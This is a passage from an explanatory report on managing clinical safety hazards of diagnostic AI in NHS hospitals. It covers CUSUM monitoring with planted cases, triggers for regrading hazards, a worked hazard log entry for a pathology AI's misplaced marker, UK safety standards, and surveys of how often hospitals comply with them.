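| Score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

One missed error does not trigger an investigation, because the next few corrections cancel it out. Three misses close together do trigger one, and the score reaches 8 at the tenth case.

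The points come from comparing the two correction rates, 60% and 90%. At 60%, an error is four times as likely to get through (0.4/0.1) and two-thirds as likely to be corrected (0.6/0.9). The whole-number points, 3 and −1, are roughly proportional to the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.39 and −0.41.

With these settings, the chart would take about 11 errors on average to detect a fall to 60%. If the rate stayed at 90%, it would give a false alarm about once in 310 errors. Eight pathologists who each received one planted error a quarter would produce 32 results a year. At that pace, the chart would typically detect the fall in about four months and give a false alarm about once a decade.

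Without planted cases, the chart would be far too slow. If the AI completely missed cancers at the rate it did in Articulate Pro, the three hospitals would take about two years to see 11 such errors, and they would still have to find the ones that nobody corrected. When pathologists share a chart, one careless pathologist among seven careful ones can also go unnoticed.

### When to regrade a hazard

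A hospital should decide in advance which events will make it reopen a grade.

| Trigger | What the team should do first |
|---|---|
| A patient comes to harm, or nearly does | Check whether the outcome was worse or more likely than the log assumed, and look for other patients with the same problem |
| The correction rate falls | Raise the likelihood of harm if the fall is real, and re-read recent cases |
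| The AI's software or the scanner changes | Run stored cases with known diagnoses through the old and new set-ups |
| The workflow changes | Write out the chain from error to injury again, leaving out any check that has gone |
| New users start | Treat their correction rate as unknown until they have done some planted cases |

Most of these events change the likelihood of harm, not its severity. The severity grade should change when a worse outcome becomes credible, which may happen when a hospital lets the AI report normal scans without a radiologist.

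The Royal College of Radiologists gives two examples of software changes that affected an AI's output. In one, an upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of women that an AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%, although nobody had changed the AI itself. The hospital had to reset the AI's threshold. In the other, the old and new versions of a lung nodule tool found different numbers of nodules in 80% of scans. For about 20% of patients, the two versions' size measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

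Hospitals should test the AI on stored cases after every change, not only when somebody complains. Staff will quickly notice an AI that flags half of all mammograms, but an update that makes it flag slightly fewer cancers could go unnoticed for years.

The college also describes an invented case in which a hospital's AI moved abnormal head scans to the top of the reading list, but only for adults. A radiographer saw bleeding on a child's scan and told nobody, assuming that the AI would flag it, and the report came hours late. The delay happened because staff relied on the AI for a patient it did not cover, not because the AI failed. A hazard log should therefore state who the users and patients are, so that the team can tell when either has changed.

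### A complete hazard log entry

The entry below shows how a hospital might log the misplaced marker after regrading it as a possible cause of death. The hospital, software version and dates are invented, and the ratings use the English scale.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The AI correctly flags a cancerous slide, but its marker is on benign tissue. |
| Use | Version 3.1, concurrent read, eight specialist pathologists, tissue map switched on. |
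| Route to harm | The pathologist checks the marked spot, dismisses the flag and misses the tumour. No other slide shows cancer. The patient receives a benign report, and the cancer spreads and kills him. |
| Severity | Major: death of one patient. |
| Event for likelihood | A patient with a misplaced marker dies because of it. |
| Existing controls | Pathologists read every slide and can order stains. Most patients with cancer have it on several slides. |
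| Initial rating | Low likelihood, rating 3. |
| Additional controls | The tissue map; training with examples of misplaced markers; a re-read of every flagged case reported as benign. |
| Residual rating | Low likelihood, rating 3. The hospital has no data yet to show that the additional controls reduce the risk. |
| Assumptions | Pathologists find the tumour in at least 90% of planted cases with a misplaced marker. The map usually shows the tumour when the marker does not. |
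| Evidence | The marker was wrong on 8 of 302 correctly flagged slides in the test submitted to the FDA. One pathologist in the reader study may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of it. The hospital has no local count and no long-term follow-up. |
| Reason for accepting the risk | In the reader study, the AI led to 59 corrections from benign to cancer and four changes the other way. Removing the marker could make small cancers harder to find. |
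| Monitoring | A count of misplaced markers, one planted case per pathologist each quarter, and a CUSUM chart. |
| Regrade at once if | A cancer is missed after a misplaced marker, the chart reaches 8, or the software, scanner, workflow or users change. |
| Owner and approval | Lead prostate pathologist; clinical safety officer. |
| Dates | Written 1 December 2026. Review by 1 June 2027. |

By the review date, the eight pathologists would have read 16 planted cases in total. Even if they found the tumour in all of them, the upper 95% bound on their failure rate would be 17%, so the hospital could not yet confirm the assumed 90% detection rate. Confirming it would take 29 cases without a failure. The team could keep the rating at 3 and set another review date.

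### What the rules require

DCB0160 requires each hospital to assess the risks of a tool in its own setting, even if other hospitals already use it. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service tells hospitals to set up a clinical risk management system, assign trained staff to it, check that the developer has met DCB0129, and plan how to monitor the risks after deployment. The process also covers maintaining the tool and eventually withdrawing it.

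The hazard log has to change along with the product. For example, UK Core, a set of specifications for exchanging health data, has a log that its maintainers update with new hazards, supporting evidence and the status of actions. A clinical safety officer must approve each version.

Neither standard explains how to monitor an AI whose performance changes. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that the standards were written for predictable software and do not define how to record such changes in a hazard log. Gigiu suggests tracking whether explanations of the AI's output shift over time, but illustrates this only with a simulated sepsis tool. NHS England may address this in its current review of the standards.

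Great Britain and the EU require manufacturers to monitor their devices once they are on sale. In Great Britain, this post-market surveillance must be in proportion to the device's risk, and includes tracking its performance and analysing feedback throughout its life. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to ask suppliers for their surveillance plan, and whether they retest the AI after updates and share incident reports from other sites. In the United States, hospitals themselves must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused, and tell the manufacturer about any serious injury it may have caused.

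A manufacturer can combine reports from many hospitals and may spot a rare fault sooner than any one hospital could. But it usually cannot see how carefully a particular hospital's pathologists check the AI's output, so the hospital has to monitor that itself.

### Do hospitals follow the standards?

Most deployments of digital tools in the NHS in England have no documented safety assessment. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 replied. They reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among deployments with data on safety assessments, 17.3% had documents for both clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, and 70.1% had none. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools were fully documented.

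The survey covered all digital health tools, not only AI. A tool may be safe without documents, and having them does not guarantee a good safety case. But if a hospital has no hazard log for a tool, it has no severity grade to update.

A follow-up study in *BMJ Innovations* looked for the reasons. According to a summary BMJ Group published in August 2026, its totals were slightly different (14,848 tools and 211 organisations that replied), but the shares were almost the same. Organisations had an average of one full-time-equivalent clinical safety officer. The average was 1.3 for NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, and 0.4 for the boards that plan local services.

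Even these figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers had other duties. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time staff spent on the standards. In 11, a senior leader, such as an associate medical director, held the role.

Oskrochi found an average of 107 deployments per trust. With 1.3 full-time officers per trust, each officer would cover about 82 deployments and have roughly 20 hours a year for each one. This estimate is rough because the surveys counted slightly different groups, but it suggests officers have little time for planted cases, charts and regular reviews of every tool. Hospitals will have to choose which tools to check most, and the Royal College of Radiologists advises them to monitor higher-risk uses more closely. A hazard wrongly graded as negligible would then get the least attention.

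The researchers also blame poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight and ineffective assessment processes. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the standards, and clinical safety officers to have a formal career path. They suggest that organisations share information about common hazards and their causes. For diagnostic AI, this could save each hospital from discovering the same failures itself, although each would still need to measure how often its own clinicians catch them.
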